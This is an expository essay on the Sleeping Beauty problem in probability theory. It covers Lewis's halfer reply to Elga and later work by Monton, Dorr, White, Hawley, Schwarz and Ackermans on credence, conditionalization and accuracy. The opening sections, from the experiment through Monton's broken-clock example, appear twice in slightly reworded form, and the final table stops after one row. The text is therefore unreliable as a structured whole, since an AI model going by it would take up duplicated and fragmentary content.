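# David Lewis's argument that Sleeping Beauty should stay at one half

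## The experiment and Lewis's argument

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about how a rational person should revise her beliefs when she does not know what time it is. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised examples of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s, and the economists Piccione and Rubinstein analysed one in a 1997 paper on forgetful decision-makers. The version philosophers now discuss comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), which gives the answer 1/3. The American philosopher David Lewis answered 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga* (2001).

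In Lewis's version, researchers first explain the whole plan to Beauty, and she believes all of it. They put her to sleep on Sunday evening and wake her briefly on Monday. At first they don't tell her what day it is. Later they tell her it is Monday, and then they erase her memory of the waking. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Tuesday too, and because they erased her memory, she cannot tell that waking from Monday's. The experiment ends on Wednesday. Beauty reasons perfectly about probabilities. When she wakes on Monday and does not yet know the day, how confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

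Philosophers state the answer as a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Under *conditionalization*, the standard rule for revising credences, the new credence in a claim A after learning evidence E equals the old credence in A given E, which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Someone who learns that a die landed on an even number raises her credence in a six from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

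Beauty's trouble is that she is ignorant of two different kinds of thing. How the coin falls is a matter of what the world is like, and evidence about that is *uncentred*. What day it is now is a matter of where she is within the world, and evidence about that is *centred*, or self-locating. On waking she has three possibilities to divide her credence among:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
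- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

She sleeps through the fourth combination, heads and Tuesday (H2). While she is awake, heads is true exactly when she is in H1, so her credence in heads is P(H1).

### What Lewis and Elga agree on

Lewis and Elga share most of their assumptions. Both hold that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, since she knows that the coin is fair. They agree that waking gives her no new uncentred evidence, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once, and both have her update by conditionalization when she learns that it is Monday. They also both set P(T1) = P(T2). T1 and T2 are two moments in the same possible world, so the same uncentred facts hold at both, and they feel the same to Beauty. Elga needs only what he calls a "highly restricted principle of indifference" to give them equal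 credence.

Lewis rejects extending that principle to all three possibilities, which would give heads a credence of 1/3, on the grounds that H1 feels the same as well. H1 and T1 belong to different worlds, and Beauty has information about how likely those worlds are. Lewis's example is a coin biased 999 to 1. Beauty's three possible wakings would be just as indistinguishable with that coin, so dividing her credence equally among them would still give heads 1/3, whichever side the bias favoured, which is absurd. Lewis's and Elga's own methods both avoid this result. If the bias favours heads, Lewis's method gives heads a credence of 0.999 and Elga's gives 999/1001, or about 0.998.

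Another short argument for 1/3 is that, over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of all wakings follow heads. But about half of the experiments have heads, and the dispute is over which proportion Beauty's credence should match. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote down a rule for each. One matches credence to the long-run share of wakings and gives 1/3 to each possibility. The other splits the probability of a whole course of events evenly among the wakings within it, which gives 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each tails waking. They had no firm view about which rule was right, though they noticed that the second can lead its user to accept bad bets. If Beauty is offered a bet at each waking that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails, a credence of 1/2 leads her to accept. After tails she accepts twice, so she loses 45 cents per experiment on average.

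A halfer can reply that someone who foresees making the same choice at every waking should count the tails loss twice, as Hawley (2010) explains for a similar bet in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*. Her expected gain is then half of $1.10 minus half of $2, which is negative, so she declines the bet while keeping her credence at 1/2. Betting behaviour alone therefore does little to show which credence is correct, and Elga's argument does not use it.

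### Two derivations

Elga works backwards from the moment when Beauty learns that it is Monday. The researchers could toss the coin either before waking her on Monday or that night, since the result only affects what happens on Tuesday. Her credence should be the same either way, so Elga supposes that they toss it on Monday night. Once she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Learning that it is Monday is learning that she is in H1 or T1, so by conditionalization P(H1 given H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1). Elga and Lewis both assume that P(T1) = P(T2), so all three probabilities are equal. They sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

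Lewis starts from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. He argues that waking gives her no evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and P(H1) = 1/2. The probability of tails is also 1/2, and since P(T1) = P(T2), each is 1/4.

| | P(H1) | P(T1) | P(T2) | Credence that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

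Both derivations are valid, but each man's conclusion contradicts a premise of the other's. Lewis denies that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday; on his figures it rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Elga denies that waking should leave her credence in heads unchanged. The two denied premises are inconsistent given the common ground. Since Beauty wakes only on Monday if the coin lands heads, her credence in heads equals her credence in heads given Monday multiplied by her credence that it is Monday. If her credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, her credence that it is Monday must be 1 and her credence in T2 must be 0.

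Thirders side with Elga, while Lewisian halfers follow Lewis in moving to 2/3 once Beauty learns the day. Double halfers answer 1/2 both before and after she learns it, which usually requires changing the rule for updating. Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026).

### Lewis's premise and the broken clock

Lewis's derivation has only one premise that Elga does not already accept, which Lewis labels L1. It states that only "new relevant evidence, centred or uncentred, produces a change in credence", and that the evidence Beauty has on waking is not relevant to heads versus tails. The printed text gives this evidence as "H1 or H2 or H3", but it must mean H1 or T1 or T2, the claim that she is now in one of her wakings.

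L1 combines two claims. One is a general rule about rational change of belief, which Ackermans calls the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence. The other is a judgement about this experiment, that finding oneself awake now is no evidence about the coin. Many thirders dispute the second claim. They hold that being awake is relevant evidence because it rules out H2. The general rule also has problems.

Conditionalization cannot take Beauty from her Sunday credences to her Monday ones. On Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday, so she gives credence 0 to its being Monday or Tuesday, and conditionalizing never raises a credence from 0. Lewis had once asked what happens to decision theory if centred possibilities replace uncentred ones, and had answered "Not much". Elga quotes the remark and replies that at least one new question arises, which is how to update beliefs over time. L1 is Lewis's answer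 to that question. It resembles conditionalizing on irrelevant evidence, but it needs separate support because conditionalization does not cover this case.

Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, offers a counterexample. Fred wakes after a very long sleep in a windowless room. His clock reads 11 a.m., so he is confident that it is light outside. Then he drops and breaks the clock, forgets whether it read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m., and becomes less confident that it is light. His credence falls because he has lost evidence, not because he has learned that the clock read one or the other. He already believed that it read 11 a.m., which implies this, so adding the weaker belief would not have changed his credence.

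I think most readers on either side would accept this as a refutation of the rule as Lewis worded it.

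## The experiment and Lewis's argument

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about how a rational person should revise her beliefs when she does not know what time it is. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff devised examples of this kind in unpublished work in the 1980s, and the economists Piccione and Rubinstein analysed one in a 1997 paper on forgetful decision-makers. The version that philosophers now discuss comes from Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), in which he answered 1/3. The American philosopher David Lewis answered 1/2 in *Sleeping Beauty: reply to Elga* (2001).

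In Lewis's telling, researchers first explain the whole plan to Beauty, and she believes all of it. They put her to sleep on Sunday evening and wake her briefly on Monday, at first without telling her the day. Later they tell her that it is Monday, and then they erase her memory of the waking. If a fair coin lands heads, she sleeps through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Tuesday, and because of the erasure she cannot tell that waking from Monday's. The experiment is over on Wednesday. The question is how confident Beauty, who reasons perfectly about probabilities, should be that the coin lands heads when she wakes on Monday and does not yet know the day.

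Philosophers state the answer as a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The standard rule for revising credences is *conditionalization*, which sets the new credence in a claim A equal to the old credence in A given the evidence E, or P(A and E) divided by P(E). Someone who learns that a die has landed on an even number moves her credence in a six from 1/6 to (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

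Beauty is ignorant of two different kinds of thing. How the coin falls is a matter of what the world is like, and evidence about that is *uncentred*. What day it is now is a matter of where she is within the world, and evidence about that is *centred*, or self-locating. On waking she has three possibilities to divide her credence among:

- H1: the coin lands heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin lands tails and it is Monday.
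- T2: the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday.

Beauty sleeps through the fourth combination, heads and Tuesday (H2). While she is awake, the coin landed heads exactly when she is in H1 (heads and Monday), so her credence in heads is P(H1).

### What Lewis and Elga agree on

The two philosophers share most of their assumptions. Both hold that on Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, since she knows that the coin is fair, and that waking gives her no new uncentred evidence, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Both have her update by conditionalization when she learns that it is Monday, and both set P(T1) = P(T2). T1 and T2 feel the same from the inside, and the same uncentred facts hold at both because they are moments in the same possible world. Elga needs only what he calls a "highly restricted principle of indifference" to give them equal credence.

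Lewis rejects extending that principle to all three possibilities, even though H1 feels the same as the other two. The extension would give heads a credence of 1/3, but it would give the same answer for a coin biased 999 to 1, whichever side the bias favoured, because Beauty's possible wakings would be just as indistinguishable. That is absurd. H1 and T1 belong to different worlds, and Beauty has information about how likely those worlds are. Lewis and Elga both take that information into account in their own arguments. If the bias favours heads, Lewis's method gives heads a credence of 0.999 and Elga's gives 999/1001, or about 0.998.

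Another short argument for 1/3 is that, over many repetitions of the experiment, about a third of all wakings follow heads. Heads also comes up in about half of the experiments, and the dispute is over which proportion Beauty's credence should match. Piccione and Rubinstein wrote down a rule for each. The first matches credence to the long-run share of wakings, which gives 1/3 to each of the three possible wakings. The second splits the probability of each coin result evenly among the wakings that follow it, which gives 1/2 to the heads waking and 1/4 to each tails waking. They had no firm view about which rule was right, but they noticed that the second can lead Beauty to accept bad bets. If she is offered a bet at each waking that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails, she accepts it with credence 1/2. After tails she accepts it twice, so she loses an average of 45 cents per experiment.

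A halfer can decline this bet and still keep her credence at 1/2. Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, explains for a similar bet that someone who foresees making the same choice at every waking can count the tails loss twice. Her expected gain is then half of $1.10 minus half of $2, a loss of 45 cents, so she declines. Betting behaviour alone therefore does little to settle which credence is right, and Elga's argument does not use it.

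### Two derivations

Elga works backwards from the moment when Beauty learns that it is Monday. The researchers could toss the coin before waking her, or they could wake her on Monday and toss it afterwards, since the result affects only what happens on Tuesday. Her credence should be the same either way. If they toss it afterwards, then once she knows that it is Monday, she is considering a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. Learning that it is Monday is learning that she is in H1 or T1. By conditionalization, P(H1 given H1 or T1) = 1/2, and so P(H1) = P(T1). Given the shared assumption that P(T1) = P(T2), all three are equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3.

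Lewis works forwards from Sunday, when Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. On waking she gets no evidence that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads, P(H1), is still 1/2. Her credence in tails is therefore also 1/2, and since P(T1) = P(T2), each is 1/4.

| Answer on waking | P(H1) | P(T1) | P(T2) | Credence that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

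Both derivations are valid, but Lewis and Elga each reject one of the other's premises. Lewis denies that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday; on his figures it rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. Elga denies that her credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. The two premises are inconsistent with the common ground. Since Beauty is never awake on Tuesday after heads, her credence in heads equals her credence in heads given Monday multiplied by her credence that it is Monday. If her credence in heads and her credence in heads given Monday are both 1/2, her credence that it is Monday must be 1, and her credence in T2 must be 0.

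Thirders agree with Elga that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. Lewisian halfers agree with Lewis that it should be 1/2 and rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Double halfers say it should be 1/2 both before and after she learns this. Most published positions are thirder, according to *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026).

### Lewis's premise and the broken clock

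Lewis's derivation adds one premise, which he labels L1, to the common ground. L1 is that only "new relevant evidence, centred or uncentred, produces a change in credence", and that the evidence Beauty has on waking is not relevant to heads versus tails. The printed text gives this evidence as "H1 or H2 or H3", but Lewis must mean H1 or T1 or T2, meaning that she is now in one of her possible wakings.

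L1 combines two claims. One is a general rule about rational change of belief, which Ackermans calls the Principle of Irrelevant Evidence. The other is a judgement about this experiment, that finding oneself awake now is no evidence about the coin. Many thirders reject the judgement because they hold that being awake is relevant, since it rules out H2. The general rule also has problems.

L1 needs support of its own, even though it might look like plain conditionalization in a case where the evidence makes no difference. Conditionalization cannot take Beauty from her Sunday credences to her Monday ones. On Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday, so she gives credence 0 to its being Monday or Tuesday, and conditionalizing never raises a credence of 0. Lewis had once asked what happens to decision theory if centred possibilities replace uncentred ones, and had answered "Not much". Elga quotes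 the remark and replies that at least one new question arises, about how to update beliefs over time. L1 is Lewis's answer to that question.

Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, offers a counterexample. Fred wakes in a windowless room after a very long sleep. His clock reads 11 a.m., so he is confident that it is light outside. Then he drops the clock, it shatters, and he forgets whether it read 11 a.m. or 11 p.m. He becomes less confident that it is light because he has lost evidence. He still believes that the clock read one or the other, but his earlier belief that it read 11 a.m. already implied this, so adding the weaker belief would have changed nothing.

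The rule is false as Lewis worded it, but it is easy to repair. Hawley proposes a principle he calls inertia, under which a person's credence should stay the same as long as they neither gain nor lose relevant evidence and their faculties keep working properly. Lewis's argument can use this principle instead, provided Beauty loses no relevant evidence between Sunday night and Monday morning.

Lewis remarks that Beauty's memory is erased only after the Monday waking, so she does not seem to have forgotten anything when she wakes that morning. Monton answers that she has still lost track of the day, because she knew what day it was on Sunday and now she does not. One might object that her Sunday belief has merely gone out of date, as everyone's does overnight. To meet this objection, Monton divides time into 24-hour "Tays" that run from 11 a.m. to 11 a.m. Beauty falls asleep at 11 p.m. on Sunday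 and wakes at 9 a.m. on Monday, within the same Tay. She knew which Tay it was on Sunday night, and she no longer knows on Monday morning even though the Tay has not changed.

Hawley denies even this. He argues that Beauty has forgotten nothing by Monday morning, so she should be certain that it is Monday, and that worrying it might be Tuesday is like worrying that one might be dreaming. The comparison is strained, because Beauty knows that a fair coin decides whether she has a second waking just like this one, and nobody knows of similar odds that they are having a vivid dream. Hawley's view also makes her certain of a falsehood on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. Lewis cannot accept this view, because he gives T2 a credence of 1/4. He has to grant that Beauty has lost track of the day and maintain that this does not change her credence in heads.

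That is a coherent position. In 2017 Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time*, described a sleeper who knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. A noise will wake her at 2 a.m. if either toss lands heads, and at 3 a.m. if both land tails. When it wakes her, she can't tell which hour it is. She should be 3/4 confident that it is 2 a.m., but still only 1/2 confident that the first toss landed heads. These are Lewis's figures, with 2 a.m. in place of Monday. The analogy is imperfect, because this sleeper wakes once either way and Beauty wakes twice after tails, but it shows that losing track of time need not change a credence about a coin. Ackermans, a critic of Lewis, agrees that losing track of the day does not itself change Beauty's credence about the coin, and attributes the whole shift to the evidence of being woken.

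Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, bases his case for 1/2 on the memory erasure, which Lewis had set aside. If the coin lands tails, whatever credences Beauty adopts on Monday will recur on Tuesday, so on Sunday she should favour the credences she expects to be most accurate across her wakings. If the accuracy of the two tails wakings is added up, H1, T1 and T2 carry equal weight and the best credence in heads is 1/3. If it is averaged, as Schwarz prefers, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the best credence is 1/2. He grants that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports 1/3, which is a large concession because Lewis's case rested on what her evidence is. Schwarz defends 1/2 only as the best policy for someone in danger of losing information.

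The policy's result also depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory, a detail nobody had thought important. In Schwarz's version, they erase it only after tails. In Lewis's version, they erase it on Monday however the coin lands, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday with no memories later than Sunday's, and that waking is included in the average too. The weight on H1 falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and as Ackermans points out, the policy then gives 1/3. In Elga's version, which adds an erasure on Tuesday, it gives 3/7. Ackermans finds that averaging only over moments Beauty cannot tell apart gives 1/2 in all three versions.

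### Elga's explanation and the Reflection Principle

Elga must also explain why Beauty's credence changes, since he holds that she receives no new information (by which he means uncentred evidence) and suffers no mishap. He answers that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. It was irrelevant on Sunday, because even if she had been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, she would have given heads 1/2 either way. On Monday her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of these, weighted by her credence in each day: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

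Monton objects that the day mattered on Sunday too. If Beauty had not known the day of the week then, she would have given heads 3/7, because one of the seven possible days is Tuesday. This objection does not apply under Elga's definition of relevance, which covers only times compatible with what she believes, and on Sunday she is certain that it is Sunday. Monton instead proposes that forgetting the day justifies the change in her credence. Neither explanation singles out 1/3 as the new credence. The day is also relevant on Lewis's figures, which give heads 2/3 given Monday and 0 given Tuesday. But they give Monday a probability of 3/4 and Tuesday 1/4, so her overall credence in heads is still 1/2. Losing track of the day lowers Beauty's credence below 1/2 only if it would have been 1/2 had she known it was Monday, which Lewis denies.

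The move to 1/3 also conflicts with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. Under Elga's cautious version, if someone is certain that she will have credence x in a claim tomorrow, and that she will receive no new information and suffer no cognitive mishap in the meantime, she should have credence x in it now. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, though she is certain that it will be 1/3 on Monday morning. Elga takes this as a counterexample to the principle.

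Monton examines a way of saving Reflection. Van Fraassen holds that a person who has forgotten something should have a vague credence, a range instead of a number, and that Reflection requires only that today's credence fall within the range. Beauty's credence in heads on waking could then be the range from 0 to 1/2, which includes Sunday's 1/2. Elga's derivation does not rule this out, because he assumes that her credence is a single number. But when she learns that it is Monday, the usual method updates every value in the range separately, and a value of 0 stays at 0, so she could never settle on 1/2, or on Lewis's 2/3. Monton concludes that Reflection does not apply to people who forget.

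David Lewis's answer is consistent with Reflection when Beauty wakes but violates it later the same day. On Sunday his Beauty is certain she will have credence 2/3 in heads once she knows it is Monday. Learning the day rules out no possible world, so by Elga's definition it is not new information, and the cautious version of Reflection applies to her too. On the usual view, as Peter J. Lewis describes it in *Credence and self-location* (2010), thirders must give up or modify conditionalization and Reflection, while halfers must give up or modify the Principal Principle, David Lewis's own rule that credence should match known chance unless one has inadmissible evidence. On Elga's wording of Reflection, halfers who follow David Lewis must give that up as well.

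## Versions in which Beauty is also conscious on Tuesday after heads

Many thirders reject Lewis's premise L1 because they think being awake rules out H2 (heads and Tuesday). This objection is awkward in the original story because Beauty has no experiences in H2, so she never gets to wonder whether she is in it before waking rules it out. Several philosophers have changed the story to give her that chance by making her conscious on Tuesday after heads too. Halfers often accept the answer 1/3 for the changed stories, and the dispute is then about whether that answer also holds in the original.

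### Dorr's two drugs

In 2002 the philosopher Cian Dorr, defending Elga, described an experiment in which Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands. After tails, the researchers give her the usual drug, which destroys her memory of Monday. After heads, they give her a weaker drug that only delays the memory. Her first minute awake on Tuesday feels just as it would have after the stronger drug, and then her memories of Monday return.

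During the first minute Beauty has no reason to favour any of the four possibilities, so she gives 1/4 each to H1, H2, T1 and T2. If the minute passes and no memories return, she can rule out H2. Nothing has happened that bears on the other three, so they keep their proportions, and her credence in heads becomes (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3.

Dorr holds that the original Beauty should give the same answer. White (2006) notes in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* that Dorr supports this with reasoning like that of the sorites paradox, in which many tiny steps add up to a large one. If a delay of a minute leads to 1/3, so should a slightly shorter delay, and so on down to no delay. Frank Arntzenius independently reached much the same argument. In his version, Beauty has a vivid dream on Tuesday after heads, and she can find out that she is dreaming by pinching herself, because it doesn't hurt.

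The last case in Dorr's series differs slightly from Elga's experiment, because Beauty still wakes on Tuesday after heads, with her memories intact. Dorr later admitted in *A challenge for halfers* that he had "sneakily changed the story" and explained why. He thinks 1/3 is exactly right only if the coin makes no difference to the expected amount of conscious, rational life in the universe. In ordinary cases one extra waking is negligible. But if Beauty were the only rational being in the universe, and tails doubled her conscious life, he thinks she should answer 1/2. So Dorr grants that whether Beauty is conscious on Tuesday after heads can matter in principle.

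Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, accepts both of Dorr's calculations but rejects the comparison with the original case. In Dorr's version, Beauty could have discovered that she was in H2, because returning memories would have raised her credence in heads to 1. Their failure to return therefore has to lower it. The original Beauty would be asleep in H2, so she could never discover that she was in it. Since she learns nothing from her memories failing to return, Bradley concludes that we can infer nothing about her from Dorr's version.

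### White's unreliable waking device

White raises a different problem for Dorr, and for Elga too. Suppose a device tries to wake Beauty each time the original experiment would have woken her, and succeeds with chance c. When c is below 1, she might sleep through the whole experiment, so on waking she learns, even by a halfer's standards, that she wakes at least once. The chance of this is c after heads and 1 − (1 − c)² after tails, because the device then gets two tries. Conditionalizing on it gives heads a credence of 1/(3 − c). That is 1/2 when the device never fails, 0.4 when it works half the time, and close to 1/3 when it hardly ever works.

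Dorr's and Elga's arguments give 1/3 whatever the value of c. White finds this unacceptable because he thinks the strength of Beauty's news clearly depends on c. But a thirder can explain why the answer stays the same. If Beauty's evidence is that she is awake *now*, the chance of that evidence is c in each of H1, T1 and T2, so c cancels out.

Dorr uses White's method against halfers. He puts Beauty in a room with a skylight, where the weather on each day is equally likely to be in any of n states, independently of the other day and of the coin. If she wakes and sees rain, she learns that she wakes at least once in the rain, which is more likely if she wakes twice. White's method then gives heads a probability of n/(3n − 1), which is 1/2 if only one kind of weather is possible, 2/5 if there are two, and nearly 1/3 if there are many. Real wakings differ in many small ways, such as traffic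 noise or hunger, so a halfer who reasons like this should say that Beauty's answer is 1/2 only if she is certain that both wakings would be identical. Dorr adds that if Beauty wakes with her eyes shut, this halfer must say that she should answer 1/2 even though she knows that whatever she sees on opening them will lower her answer. That seems a worse result than the one White objects to. Halfers can avoid it by refusing to conditionalize on the uncentred news alone, but White's objection to the thirders depends on conditionalizing that way.

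### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans designed a case in which Beauty is conscious on Tuesday after heads but can't discover that she is in H2. The experiment is the same as Lewis's, except that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. In each dream, she knows that she is dreaming and reasons as well as she does awake. On Tuesday after heads, nobody wakes her after the dream.

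While she dreams, her credence in heads should be 1/2. She has lost track of the day since Sunday, but she dreams on both days whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the day has no bearing on the coin yet. Hawley's inertia, the repaired version of Lewis's rule, therefore also keeps her at 1/2. In either dream her latest memories are from Sunday, so she can't tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. She must then give H2 some of the 1/2 that belongs to heads, which leaves H1 with a credence x below 1/2.

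Then the researchers wake her. She rules out H2, and what remains is H1, with credence x, and tails, with credence 1/2. By conditionalization her new credence in heads is

P(heads) = x / (x + 1/2),

which is below 1/2 whenever x is. If x is 0.4, for example, the result is about 0.44.

Up to this point Ackermans uses only principles that Lewis accepts. Beauty's evidence in the dream is her waking evidence without the news that someone has woken her. Lewis calls that news irrelevant, so L1 gives the dreaming credence of 1/2. Lewis also grants that she doesn't know the day. In the last step she conditionalizes on evidence about when she is, as Lewis has her do when she learns that it is Monday.

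Ackermans reaches exactly 1/3 by further assuming that dreaming Beauty gives Monday and Tuesday equal credence and treats the day and the coin as independent. Then x = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and P(heads) = (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3. Lewis would also find this hard to reject, because in the dream his reason for setting P(T1) = P(T2) applies to H1 and H2 as well. Each therefore gets half of 1/2, without the assumption of independence.

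The dream also removes an objection to an older argument. Terry Horgan had proposed that the original Beauty start with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four possibilities and then rule out H2. Joel Pust objected that she can't give positive credence to a possibility in which she is unconscious. Dreaming Beauty is conscious in H2, and she has all four credences before anyone wakes her.

### Replies to the dreaming argument

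A halfer could extend Hawley's view, which Schwarz calls steadfast halfing, and hold that Beauty is certain in her dream that it is Monday. Then x is 1/2 and waking teaches her nothing. But the researchers then also teach her nothing when they tell her it is Monday, so her credence in heads can't rise to 2/3 as Lewis's view requires.

Another reply is that conditionalization may apply only when the pieces of evidence a person might receive form a partition, meaning that she is sure to receive exactly one of them. Dreaming Beauty might learn that she is not in H2, but she can't learn that she is. Ackermans answers with an example. Someone knows that it is June and gives all thirty dates equal credence. A fair coin has landed, and if it landed heads and today is not 1 June, she will die within five seconds. Five seconds pass and she is still alive. She could never have learned that she had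 died, but she should clearly be almost sure of tails now, and conditionalization gives heads only 1/31. She could keep heads at 1/2 only by moving all her credence in heads on the other 29 dates to heads on 1 June, which is absurd. Keeping Lewis's answer in the dreaming case requires moving credence from H2 to H1 in the same way.

The June example also weakens Bradley's reply to Dorr. Survival is good evidence in that example, even though not surviving could never have been evidence for anyone. So Beauty's inability to discover that she is in H2 doesn't by itself make being awake uninformative.

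The remaining reply is that the original Beauty doesn't dream, so the two cases differ. Ackermans regards this as the only plausible reply, and argues that it requires giving up *evidentialism*, the view that if a person's relevant evidence is the same in two situations, the same credences are permissible in both. After waking, the dreaming Beauty has all the evidence that the dreamless Beauty has, plus a memory of a dream. That memory isn't evidence about the coin, because she dreams whether it lands heads or tails. It would be evidence if the researchers caused dreams only after heads.

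Someone who rejects evidentialism can say that the route to a belief matters, and that updating in two steps (Sunday to dream, dream to waking) rightly gives a different result from updating in one. Ackermans asks why, if the two-step answer is better, the dreamless Beauty shouldn't work out what she would have believed after a dream and adopt that belief. This doesn't rule out every such view, and Ackermans claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. The argument is stronger against Lewis himself, because his case for 1/2 was entirely about evidence.

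### Schwarz's defence from accuracy

Schwarz rejects evidentialism, so he can grant that Beauty's evidence supports heads only to degree 1/3 and still defend 1/2. Her knowledge of the set-up supports all four combinations of coin and day equally, and being awake rules out H2. But he points out that on the standard Bayesian view, a person's credences depend on her earlier credences as well as her present evidence. He therefore asks how Beauty, on Sunday, should plan to revise her credences.

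Schwarz compares plans by expected accuracy, which is how close the resulting credences are expected to be to the truth. In ordinary cases the best plan by this standard is to conditionalize, so it is a natural standard to use when memory loss interferes with conditionalizing. If only accuracy on Monday morning counted, Beauty should plan to wake up certain that it is Monday. But after tails the researchers reset her mind, so she would also wake up on Tuesday certain that it is Monday. Schwarz concludes that accuracy at both wakings must count.

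The answer depends on how Beauty counts inaccuracy across her wakings. Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, had already compared the options using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. If Beauty adds up her inaccuracy over the two tails wakings, a credence of 1/3 in heads does better than 1/2, with an expected score of 1/3 against 3/8. If she averages over the two wakings, 1/2 does better, with an expected score of 1/4 against 5/18 for 1/3. Kierland and Monton saw no conclusive reason to prefer minimizing the total or the average, and held that both answers are permissible.

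Schwarz's weights lead to the same two answers on every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy. A measure is strictly proper if, when expected accuracy is calculated using any set of probabilities, that same set scores higher than every other. With such a measure, Beauty's best credences are the weights of the possible wakings, rescaled to sum to 1.

| Treatment of the two tails wakings | Weight of H1 | Weight of T1 | Weight of T2 | Best credence in heads |
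|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To choose between adding and averaging, Schwarz imagines Fred, who lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While Fred sleeps, a teleporter scans and destroys his body and builds a copy on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it builds a second copy on Tuesday. Fred has no memory problems, but any plan he makes for his beliefs will take effect once after heads and twice after tails, just as Beauty's does. If he adds, he should wake with credence 2/3 in tails. Schwarz thinks this is wrong, because adding would also make anyone who is unsure whether people constantly split into copies, as they do on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, ever more confident that they do, without any relevant evidence. Kierland and Monton make a similar point about worlds that split every second,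 and they favour averaging when the copies are different people.

Schwarz also objects that adding accuracy scores makes it matter whether they are positive or negative. If they are positive, splitting into many people with wildly inaccurate beliefs is better than remaining one person with accurate ones. If they are negative, remaining one person with inaccurate beliefs is better than splitting into many with accurate ones. Averaging the scores avoids both results.

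The Fred case supports 1/2 for Beauty less than it first seems to. After heads, nobody is on the moon on Tuesday, whereas Beauty still exists on Tuesday but is asleep. Schwarz himself notes this difference and says that Fred's evidence arguably supports 1/2. A thirder can therefore agree that Fred should stay at 1/2, explain this by his evidence, and keep 1/3 for Beauty.

Schwarz's account explains why Dorr's version has a different answer. In the form he discusses, the researchers reset Beauty's memory whichever way the coin lands, so her plan takes effect twice after heads as well. All four wakings get a weight of 1/4, and she moves to 1/3 once she rules out H2. On this view, the answer depends on whether her earlier beliefs come back on Tuesday after heads. Schwarz says the answer to the original problem would still be 1/2 even if she were awake then, as long as nobody had reset her memory.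 The dreaming argument fails for Schwarz's version of the experiment for the same reason, as Ackermans accepts. If the researchers erase her memory only after tails, she would remember Monday in a dream on Tuesday after heads. If she dreams without such memories, she can therefore rule out H2 before she wakes.

### Ackermans's objections and the repaired rule

Ackermans mainly objects that the averaging rule counts moments that should make no difference, such as the Wednesday waking that lowers its answer to 1/3 in Lewis's version. Schwarz averages over all of Beauty's "doxastic successors", the later moments at which her Sunday plan directly fixes her beliefs. In Elga's version, the researchers give the drug after every waking, so these moments include a Wednesday waking after either result. The rule then splits the 1/2 for heads between two moments and the 1/2 for tails between three. H1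 gets 1/4 while T1 and T2 get 1/6 each, so the best credence in heads is 3/7. But Beauty always knows when it is Wednesday, and her accuracy on Wednesday has nothing to do with her accuracy on Monday.

Ackermans illustrates the problem with a longer experiment. After heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday. After tails, she wakes every day for a million days, and the researchers erase her memory each time. They tell her the date as soon as she wakes on every day except the first two, so on Monday and Tuesday she is in the same position as the original Beauty. Averaging spreads the 1/2 for tails over a million days, so T1 and T2 get one two-millionth each, while H1 keeps 1/2. Her credence in heads on Monday should then be about 0.999998, which is plainly wrong.

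Ackermans's repair is to average only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart. This also stops the 999,998 labelled days from affecting her answer when she wakes without knowing the day.

| Version | Credence in heads, Schwarz's rule | Credence in heads, repaired rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's | 1/3 | 1/2 |
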